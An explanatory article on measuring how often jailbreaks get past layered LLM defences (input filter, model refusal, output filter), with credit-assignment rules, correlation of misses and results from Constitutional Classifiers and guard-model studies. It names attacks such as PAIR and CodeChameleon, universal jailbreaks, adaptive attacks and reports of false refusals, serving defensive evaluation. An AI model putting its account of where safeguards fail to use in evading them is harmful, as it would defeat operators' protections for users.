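# Estimating a layered AI system's jailbreak success rate from its input filter, model refusal and output filter

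## What are the layers, and what counts as a successful jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of putting a request to an AI model so that it gives an answer its developer meant it to withhold. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests for help with weapons, fraud, violence and similar harms. That training can fail, so many deployed systems also have filters around the model. A harmful request then has to get past three safeguards, or layers: an input filter, which can block the request before the model answers; model refusal, the model's trained tendency to decline; and an output filter, which can block an answer or cut it off partway through.

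Luo and Han (2026) point out in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that researchers have mostly tested such defences in isolation. The operator of a system needs to know how often a jailbreak gets through all of them. Whether the separate results can be combined to give that rate depends first on what each result counts.

### One request and three layers

Suppose a user wants instructions for hacking a cash machine and has disguised the request. The input filter reads it first. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Many of these classifiers are language models trained for the job, called guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any request whose score reaches it. If the cash-machine request scores lower, it goes on to the model.

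The model now either refuses or complies. Its tendency to refuse comes from training, so the operator has no setting for this layer comparable to a filter's threshold. The model may also refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

If the model complies, the output filter scores the answer. Some output filters wait for the complete text, and some read the request alongside it. Others work while the answer is still streaming to the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming filter built at Anthropic. At every token (a word or part of a word), the filter estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the stream once the estimate crosses the threshold. The user doesn't have to wait for a verdict, but the filter can't remove text already on the screen, so even a short delay in stopping the stream can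 matter. A bug in Anthropic's test system let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one tester's report looked like a complete break of the defences until the team traced it to the bug.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as a formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

Here P is the user's prompt. The inner filter checks it, the model answers whatever gets through, and the outer filter checks the answer. On their definition an attack succeeds only if both filters pass the text in front of them and a judge finds that the final output fulfils the attacker's goal. The definition has no separate term for model refusal, because a refusal would fail the judge's test anyway. Anyone who wants to know what each layer contributes has to split it out, which gives four conditions:

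1. The input filter passes the request.
2. The model complies.
3. The output filter passes the answer.
4. The answer serves the original harmful goal.

All four have to hold for the same attempt. Counting only the filters can overstate an attack's success, as a test by Xin and colleagues shows. They ran an attack called DeepInception against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and checked both the prompts and the answers with OpenAI's moderation filter. Both passed in 27% of the attempts. Yet the attack's success rate against the same model with no filter rounded to zero. The judge counted none of the answers that got through as a success.

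### Harmful in tone, useless in substance

A grader decides whether the answer serves the goal. The grader can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model. It should compare the answer with what the attacker originally meant to ask, because disguising a request can change its subject. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way.

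*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about physical assault, which the model answered by discussing "assault on the internet". The usual automated graders counted this as a success because the text was harmful, but a human reader would say that the attacker had gained nothing. Liu and colleagues sort answers into five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. If the cash-machine answer advised the thief to find a weakness, exploit it and leave with the money, it would be unhelpful. Detailed instructions that could not work would be incorrect. To tell these cases apart, their grader receives an "anchored reference", which lists the subject of the original request and the points that a real answer would have to cover.

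They tried this on 200 harmful requests, with five attacks and four models, and took the majority vote of five graduate students as the standard. A widely used GPT-4 grading method overstated the success rate by 27 percentage points on average. For one attack on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the success rate was 20.5% by the students' vote, 78% by the GPT-4 method and 17.5% by the anchored grader. Much of the anchored grader's accuracy seems to come from the reference. On Llama-2-7B, it scored the same attack at 14% with the reference and 33% without it, against a human count of 15.5%. All four models were small or old, so the size of the gap may be different on current systems.

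Graders can also undercount jailbreaks. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 answers to eight graders, which reported success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%, largely because some small models labelled compliant answers as evasion. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) also found that the rate for identical answers depends heavily on the judge. Bin Safi's graders classed far more of the answers, between 38.4% and 61.4%, as non-refusals, so an evaluator who counts every non-refusal as a jailbreak is not measuring compliance.

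Attackers need a useful answer, and for a time this gave defenders some extra protection. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that attacks which got past a model's guardrails tended to make its answers worse, an effect now called the jailbreak tax. The effect has since shrunk for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Attempts that get past the filters and refusal training will therefore produce a usable answer more often on a strong model.

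### Rates, thresholds and false refusals

The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that end with a harmful, usable answer. It is specific to a stated attack, set of requests and grader. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a drug trial, which can be generalized to a wider population of attacks only if the evaluator has specified that population. The rate with every layer switched on is called the residual attack success rate, and it is the one the operator wants to know.

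A layer's miss rate, the share of harmful attempts it lets through, also depends on the attempts. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 96% of plainly worded harmful prompts, a miss rate of 4%. When an attack called CodeChameleon had disguised the prompts for use against the model Mistral-7B, Llama Guard caught 43% of them at the input, a miss rate of 57%. Giving either number as "the miss rate of Llama Guard" would mislead readers.

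The threshold matters just as much. In one example, an input filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above its threshold. Five harmful requests score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
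| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The miss rate drops from 60% to zero down the table, though the filter is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The drop comes with more false refusals, which are harmless requests that get no answer because a layer blocked them or the model declined. Any filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything. Xin and colleagues tested filters on 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. PromptGuard, another filter from Meta, flagged every prompt, both harmful and harmless. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. One of the harmless requests that filters flagged in the study was for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades.

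Anthropic faced the same trade-off. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers was set for robustness and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot site, far too much for a product. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team searched over pairs of input and output thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under fixed limits. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A miss rate measured on the prototype would be a poor guide to the later system, even though the same team built both using the same general method.

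False refusals also add up across layers, since a harmless request has to pass every one. Luo and Han tested this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two commercial models they used, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, refused none of these on their own. With two guard models on the input, the systems refused 1.2%, and with guards on both input and output they refused between 7.2% and 8.0%. Luo and Han examined the rejections and attributed the higher figure to extreme borderline cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. Ordinary users might notice the false refusals less than the percentage suggests.

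### Attacks that stay put and attacks that adjust

So far we have taken the attempts as given, but a real attacker chooses them. Evaluators often use a fixed attack set, which is prepared in advance and not adjusted to the system under test. A fixed set is easy to run and allows a fair comparison between defences because each one faces the same prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence, for instance by watching what the system blocks and trying again.

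Luo and Han used a fixed set of five attacks, chosen for how well they worked against models with no added defences. They acknowledge that this choice may leave out attacks aimed at a particular defence. Sharma and colleagues attach a similar caveat to one of their own results. Their improved classifiers did well on prompts from red teamers (people recruited to break the system), but those red teamers had been working against the earlier prototype. A low success rate of this sort shows that the system stops existing attacks, but an attacker who has studied the system could succeed much more often.

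Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain that a non-expert attempting a complicated scientific process needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions in a row and cannot check whether any of them is right. One answer is therefore of little use to such a person, but a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

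Their bounty programme tested for a universal jailbreak with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five. So how alarming the same submissions look depends on how much detail the grader requires, and many individual answers got through even though nobody found a universal jailbreak.

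### Defence in depth

Engineers have long stacked imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Each safeguard is meant to be enough by itself, so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. The best-known picture of this comes from *Human error*, an article for doctors in which the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares the defences of a hospital or a power plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

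People who work on AI safety have adopted both the idea and the image. Sharma and colleagues describe their filters as slices in a Swiss cheese model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI. It also warns that such methods are unlikely to be sufficient on their own, because they concentrate on preventing accidents. This limitation matters for jailbreaks because a jailbreaker deliberately searches for a path through all the slices at once. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the holes in the original metaphor open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action.

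The benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each one helps. It then gives the usual calculation, which assumes independent failures and multiplies the layers' miss rates. Three layers that each miss one attempt in ten would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, the joint failure rate stays at one in ten, and nine of the ten add nothing. For a system with three layers that each miss one attempt in ten, a million harmful attempts would produce 1,000 that get past every layer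 if failures are independent, and 100,000 if the layers always fail together.

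## How can one success rate be divided among several layers?

The totals of 1,000 and 100,000 both rest on an assumption about how the layers fail. An evaluator who can follow attempts through a real system doesn't need that assumption, because the success rate of the whole system is always a product of three shares:

residual attack success rate = P(request passes) × P(model complies, given that the request passed) × P(answer passes, given that the request passed and the model complied)

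P stands for probability, which the evaluator estimates by counting attempts. This formula, called the chain rule, holds whether or not the layers fail independently, because each share is calculated only from the attempts that got past the earlier layers.

### One thousand attempts

In an invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which gets a harmful, usable answer from the model when no layer is switched on. With the full system running, the input filter passes 200 attempts. The model complies with 120 of those 200, and the output filter passes 40 of the 120 answers. The three shares are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.333, and their product is 0.04, or 40 attempts in 1,000.

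Three layers that can each be on or off give eight configurations. Suppose the evaluator tests all of them on the same attempts:

| Layers switched on | Successful attempts out of 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Input filter | 200 | 0.20 |
| Model refusal | 300 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 100 | 0.10 |
| Input filter and model refusal | 120 | 0.12 |
| Input filter and output filter | 50 | 0.05 |
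| Model refusal and output filter | 60 | 0.06 |
| All three | 40 | 0.04 |

Model refusal lets 30% of the attempts through on its own but 60% behind the input filter, because it then receives only the 200 attempts that got past the filter, and these are harder to recognise. The output filter's miss rate rises from 10% on its own to 33% at the end of the chain. Multiplying the separate miss rates (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10) would predict 6 successes instead of 40.

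The later shares also change when an earlier layer changes. Suppose an improved input filter passes 100 attempts instead of 200. If the 100 newly blocked attempts were a fair sample of the 200, the number of successful attempts would halve, from 40 to 20. But if all 100 were among the 160 that the model or the output filter already stops, 40 attempts in this set would still succeed.

In practice, 1,000 attempts rarely start with 1,000 successes, because some fail even against a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% sample of the prompts from their bounty programme through four versions of their system. A model without refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 0.5%. They think the first figure was only 16% because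 testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

Refusal training stopped about 2 in every 16 of the prompts that could have succeeded. A reader who saw only the 14% might think it stopped the other 86% of all the prompts. The team got a similar result in a later test on chemical weapons. It first removed every prompt that failed against a model without refusal training, and 86% of the remaining prompts succeeded against the model with refusal training alone. With both filters added, fewer than 5% succeeded. Both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models refuse, but they show why an evaluator needs the top row of the table.

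In the invented case, the layers together stop 960 attempts. It seems natural to ask how many of the 960 each layer accounts for, but the answer depends on the rule for giving credit:

| Rule | Input filter | Model refusal | Output filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to the first blocker | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Loss from removing the layer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value | 0.312 | 0.257 | 0.392 | 0.96 |

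All three rules divide the protection among the layers, but not the 40 successful jailbreaks, because each of those got past every layer and a better version of any one layer might have stopped it.

### Credit for blocking first

The input filter blocks 800 attempts before any other layer can act, so the first-blocker rule gives it 0.80. Model refusal then stops 80 of the remaining 200, and the output filter stops 80 of the remaining 120. An operator can use this rule to see where attempts end in the system as it runs.

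The operator can usually get these counts from stored answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, explain why this requires no further testing when a guard model stands in front of the main model. If the guard blocks a request, the user receives a fixed refusal text and the main model never gets the request, so no attempt can be both a guard block and a model refusal. The evaluator only has to search for the exact fixed text, because a looser search would count some of the model's own refusals as guard blocks.

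Most papers publish only the combined refusals of the guard and the model, which can hide which layer stopped the attacks. In one test, Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests into images. A system whose guard could read images refused 100 out of 100, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. A system with a text-only guard refused 91 out of 100, and the guard produced none of them. The two systems look about equally safe because the model behind both, a small one called InternVL3-8B, refused most of what the guard missed. Pixtral-12B, another small model, answers such requests more readily. With no guard, 60% of the attacks on it succeeded. Two text-only guards left the rate at 59% and 61%, while the guard that could read images cut it to 2%.

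A layer can also block many attempts without preventing many successes. Zhang and colleagues tested a text guard with two models and two kinds of disguised request, using 100 prompts for each combination. The guard blocked between 28 and 30 prompts each time, but the attack success rate fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with the same model unguarded. The smallest fall, from 57 successes to 48 with 28 prompts blocked, was not statistically significant. Many of the blocked prompts would presumably have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues also say that the guard's share of refusals does not measure the harm it prevents.

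First-blocker credit also depends on the order of the layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards that run in a fixed order, starting with the checks that take little compute. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, runs before the guard model. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the probe alone blocked 89 and the guard alone blocked 98. In the assembled system, the first-blocker rule would credit the guard with at most 11 of those requests. If the guard ran first, it would get credit for 98, even though neither safeguard had changed.

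### The loss from removing a layer

An operator who wants to save money by dropping a layer instead needs to know how many more attempts would succeed without it. In the invented case, removing the input filter raises the number of successes from 40 to 60, which increases the success rate by 0.02. Removing model refusal raises the number to 50, and removing the output filter raises it to 120.

The input filter blocks 80% of the attempts on its own, but by this rule it looks nearly worthless because the other two layers would stop 780 of the 800 attempts it blocks. The three losses add up to only 110 attempts because an attempt counts only if exactly one layer would have stopped it. The other 850 failed attempts would still fail whichever single layer the operator removed.

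*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which six jailbreak probes produced 12 successful findings against a system with no defences. Refusal alone reduced the count to zero, as did usage limits alone, which capped tokens and request rates and restricted the choice of model. The full system also had none. Removing either control from the full system would leave the count at zero, because the other is enough on its own. The removal rule therefore gives neither any credit, even though removing both would return the count to 12.

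It isn't always clear what removing a layer means, either. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined a system that guards AI agents against prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. One stage of this system, a neural classifier, receives only the borderline inputs, 7,453 out of 25,000. They switched it off in different ways and counted how many of the system's decisions changed:

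- 674 decisions changed when the inputs meant for the stage went on as if the system had allowed them.
- 135 changed when those inputs stayed unresolved, which for most of them meant a block by default.
- 12 changed under the system's own rule for a classifier that is out of service, which treats every such input as malicious.

So the credit for the same classifier varied 56-fold. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then kept the stage but fixed its verdict, first at "malicious" for every input and then at "benign". The two runs differed in 152 decisions, all about attacks. No classifier in that position, however good, could have changed more than 152, because the system blocks the other borderline inputs whatever the verdict. Most of the 674 therefore came from sending the inputs down another path. Of the 19 layered defences they reviewed, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure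 their contribution, and only one evaluation specified what happened to a removed part's inputs.

Turning off an ordinary input filter means sending every request to the model, but "off" is less clear in newer designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one. The lightweight classifier never blocks anything, so its first-blocker credit is zero. If "off" means that it flags nothing, the accurate classifier receives no traffic and the filters provide no protection. If "off" means that everything goes to the accurate classifier, the system keeps all its protection but uses more compute. An evaluator who reports a removal figure for such a classifier has to say which meaning of "off" they used.

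The figure also assumes that the attempts stay the same after a layer is removed, but an attacker who notices the removal may change tactics. Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this by running a new attack search after removing the guard model from their seven-safeguard system. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 57%.

### Averaging over every order

The first-blocker rule favours layers at the front, and removal treats every layer as if it had been added last. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that avoids favouring any one position, originally for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Applied here, it involves adding the layers one at a time, recording how many more attempts each one stops when it is added, and averaging each layer's results over all possible orders.

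Three layers have six orders. The input filter comes first in two of them, where it stops 800 attempts. In one order it joins after model refusal alone and stops 180 more, and in another it joins after the output filter alone and stops 50 more. It comes last in the remaining two, where it adds 20. The average is

(800 + 800 + 180 + 50 + 20 + 20) / 6 = 311.7

or about 0.312 of the attempts. The same calculation gives 0.257 for model refusal and 0.392 for the output filter. In general notation, with n layers, the value for layer i is

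φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of layers that leaves out i, |S| is the number of layers in the set, and v(S) is the share of attempts that the set stops. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the layers of S come before i. As *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes in a different application, the values always add up to the total effect, and a part that never adds anything gets zero.

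When each layer has a fixed verdict on each attempt, the Shapley rule divides the credit for a blocked attempt equally among the layers that would stop it. A layer gets full credit if only it would stop the attempt, half if two layers would, and a third if all three would. In the invented case, each of the three layers would stop the same 590 of the 1,000 attempts, which is why the Shapley values are much closer together than the first-blocker figures.

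Luo and Han's results allow a small calculation of this kind. On two older models, a pair of guard models on the input reduced attack success by 82.3% on average, a pair on the output reduced it by 83.7%, and all four together reduced it by 94.6%. By the removal rule, the input pair is worth 10.9 points and the output pair 12.3, while their Shapley values are 46.6 and 48.0 points. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a careless reader would conclude from the first that the filters matter little and from the second that they matter a lot. The models' own refusal was on throughout the test, so it has no share in this calculation.

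Shapley values are useful for dividing the total protection among the layers without treating any layer as the first or the last. They are a poor guide to decisions about a single layer. In the invented case, model refusal has a value of 0.257, yet dropping it would let only 10 more attempts in 1,000 succeed. The layers with the highest values also need not form the best combination. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) used Shapley values to measure how useful different attacks were for making a model safer, and found that the attacks with the highest individual values did not necessarily make the best set.

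A single average can also hide large differences between configurations. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) planted false documents in the library used by a system that answers questions about UK building rules. It then tested the system's three layers of defence in all eight on/off combinations, three times each. The effect of each layer depended so strongly on which others were on that the experiment could not isolate any layer's contribution. These layers defended against false documents, not jailbreaks, but an evaluator of jailbreak defences could run into the same problem, and would do better to publish all eight results than the averages alone.

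### What the evaluator has to test

A running system's records fill in only part of the table. In the invented case, they show that 200 requests passed the input filter, the model complied with 120 of them, and 40 answers reached the user. This is enough for the chain rule and first-blocker credit. If the system also keeps the answers that the output filter blocked, the evaluator can calculate the loss from removing that filter. But the records don't show what the model would have done with the 800 requests that the input filter blocked. It would have complied with 180 of them, and the output filter would have missed 20 of those answers. Without knowing about those 20, the evaluator can't calculate the loss from removing the input filter or any of the Shapley values.

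The evaluator therefore has to send the blocked attempts through the remaining layers too, in a test setting where no answer reaches a user. This is a shared-input measurement, which tests every layer on the same attempts.

The output filter's miss rate should be measured only on harmful answers, because refusals are harmless and the filter ought to pass them. In the invented case, the model refuses 700 of 1,000 attempts and complies with 300 when there is no input filter. The output filter misses 60 of the 300 harmful answers, a miss rate of 20%. If the evaluator also counted the 700 refusals as misses, the rate would appear to be 76% (760 out of 1,000).

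Xin and colleagues calculated their output detection rates over all harmful prompts, including those that the model refused. With an attack called PAIR, Llama Guard flagged 6% of the answers from Llama-2-7B and 76% of those from Mistral-7B. The attack had succeeded on 25% of the prompts for Llama-2 and 94% for Mistral, so refusals explain only part of the difference. Even if every flagged Llama-2 answer was a success, the filter caught at most 6 out of every 25 successes, or 24%. On Mistral it caught at least 70 out of every 94, or about 74%. The two models' harmful answers probably differed in ways that made Mistral's much easier for the filter to recognise.

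To test the output filter without the influence of refusal training, the evaluator needs harmful answers to all the attempts. A version of the model without refusal training, which developers call a helpful-only model, can supply them. Sharma and colleagues used one as the starting point for their comparison. However, as the Llama-2 and Mistral figures show, its answers may be easier or harder to detect than those the deployed model writes when a jailbreak succeeds. Sharma and colleagues suspect, for example, that jailbreaks that damage the quality of an answer also make an output filter more likely to flag it. It is therefore worth testing the filter on the deployed model's harmful answers too, even though there will be fewer of them.

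With ordinary filters, which either pass a text unchanged or block it, the evaluator doesn't have to run the whole system eight times. For each attempt, these records are enough:

1. The input filter's verdict on the request.
2. The answer of the deployed model, even if the input filter blocked the request.
3. The answer of the helpful-only model.
4. The output filter's verdict and the grader's verdict on both answers.

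The row for model refusal and output filter, for instance, is the number of attempts for which the deployed model's answer is harmful and passes the output filter, whatever the input filter decided. The evaluator should store and reuse the answers, because the model may answer differently the next time. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of answers changed when they reran the same prompts, even with settings meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word.

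Each layer must also be tested on exactly the text it would receive in real use. Zhang and colleagues found that their text guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 requests when it received the disguised versions an attacker would send. It blocked 98 when it received the plain requests behind the disguise, which a deployed guard would not have. The researchers also examined the published code of several test programs and found that the data often stored both texts side by side, so an evaluator could pass on the wrong one without noticing.

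For a streaming filter, the evaluator also has to grade the text that reaches the user before the block. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system had blocked 96.7%. When only the output filter had blocked an answer, they cut it off where the filter would have stopped it and had a language model check the remaining text. In 117 cases, the text the user would have seen was already harmful. A table based only on whether each answer was blocked would count all 117 as failed attacks.

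An evaluator cannot work out the eight rows from separate records if a layer changes the text instead of just passing or blocking it. Luo and Han warn that a defence which rewrites the request may affect how the output filter behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured such an effect on 100 harmless requests. Two of their seven safeguards change what the model receives: one adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other has the model answer several altered copies of the request and takes a vote. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. For systems like this, the evaluator has to run each configuration as a whole.

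Every configuration also needs a test for false refusals. In He's experiment, each configuration with the answer-checking layer refused between 69% and 80% of the questions affected by the false documents. That was enough to meet the target for attack success, but these configurations lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy when the library was clean.

The evaluator can test all eight configurations only if each of the three layers can be switched on and off separately. Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer together with the request. If this classifier can only be switched on or off as a whole, four configurations remain: with or without the classifier, each with or without refusal training. The evaluator can still record whether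 a block came before or during the answer, but can't tell how the system would perform with only one of the two checks.

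## When may the layers' failure rates be multiplied?

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the right answer if the layers miss attempts independently, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. Testing each layer alone and multiplying the miss rates is much less work than recording every layer's verdict on every attempt, but in the invented case it predicted 6 successful attempts when there were 40. For two layers, a single number measures how far they depart from independence.

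### The correlation of misses

Suppose an evaluator tests two layers on the same attempts and writes down a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each block. The correlation between the two columns, phi (φ), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same attempts. If the layers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. For columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Alotaibi and Ahmed, who apply the formula to jailbreak defences, point out that multiplying the miss rates means assuming φ is zero.

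If two layers each miss 10% of attempts and φ is 0, 1% of attempts get past both. If φ is 0.43, the share is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. That value of φ is realistic, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median of 0.43 for pairs of language models judging the actions of AI agents. The second layer is still worth having because it stops about half of the attempts that get past the first, but an operator who multiplied the rates would expect it to stop 90% of them.

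For the same correlation, multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are more accurate. If φ is 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of attempts jointly miss 1.9%, nearly twice the product. Two layers that each miss one attempt in 1,000 jointly miss about one in 10,000, or about 100 times the product.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For miss rates p₁ ≤ p₂, Yang gives the maximum as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). If one layer misses 1% of attempts and the other 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. Between two layers with equal miss rates, a φ of 0.30 would mean a much weaker association.

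An evaluator who knows only each layer's miss rate can still bound the joint miss rate, however the layers depend on each other. The joint rate is at most the smallest single rate, because any attempt that gets past all the layers has got past the best one. With n layers, it is at least the sum of the rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative. For example, if one layer misses 700 of 1,000 attempts and another misses 600, at least 300 get past both. For good layers the lower bound is zero, so three layers that each miss 10% could jointly miss between 0% and 10% of attempts.

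Testing the layers in pairs narrows the range of possible jailbreak success rates but may not determine the exact rate. In the invented case, the values of φ for the three pairs are only 0.22, 0.25 and 0.33. The output filter misses 100 attempts, of which 50 also get past the input filter and 60 also get past model refusal. Between 10 and 50 attempts must therefore get past all three layers. Finding the actual number, 40, requires testing all three on the same attempts.

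### Why unequal difficulty is enough

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and were developed separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are plainly worded and 100 are well disguised. Each of two layers misses a plain request with probability 0.02 and a disguised one with probability 0.82. For any given request, the two layers' results are independent.

| Requests | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
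|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Disguised | 100 | 82 | 67.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 67.6 |

Each layer misses 10% of the requests, but both miss the same 6.8%, rather than the 1% that multiplying their rates would give, and φ is 0.64. Of the first layer's 100 misses, 82 are disguised requests, which the second layer also often misses. Adding a third layer of the same kind would lower the joint rate only to 5.5%, because each new layer stops 18% of the disguised requests that reach it.

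Two researchers at NASA worked out the general rule for computer programs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If two programs come from the population at random, then over all inputs

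joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the table above it is 0.0576, and adding this to 0.01 gives the 6.8%. A variance can't be negative, so in this model multiplication never overstates the joint rate, and it is correct only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

A low failure rate does not make it safe to assume that layers fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of the demands on a program are so easy that no version ever fails on them. A version picked at random fails on 0.58% of all demands. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts that two versions both fail on 0.00336% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

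Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs, deciding each answer by majority vote, would be needed to get the failure rate below one in a billion if the programs fail on average two times in 10,000. If failures were independent, five would be enough. When they assumed that some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen. They had no data on real difficulty and chose its distribution as an illustration.

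If an AI filter with a fixed threshold always gives the same verdict on the same text, its probability of missing a particular request is either 0 or 1. Two such filters are trivially independent on any given request, because neither verdict is random. Whether their miss rates can be multiplied then depends entirely on how much the sets of requests they miss overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

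The best-known test of independence comes from the same field. Engineers had hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

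Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program because testing with a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then made a shared-input measurement by running all 27 programs on the same million random cases and comparing the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results in 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas about 126 such cases would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

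Some pairs of programs failed together as often as their failure counts allowed. One program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed in 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to misunderstandings that several programmers shared. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required, and the two methods can disagree when numerical precision is limited. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Finding a shared fault doesn't tell an engineer how many failures will coincide. The cosine mistake caused more than one program to fail on the same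 case only eight times, but the straight-line mistake caused one program to fail in 37 cases, and another program with the same mistake failed in all 37.

The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and there was only one task, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. They also did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

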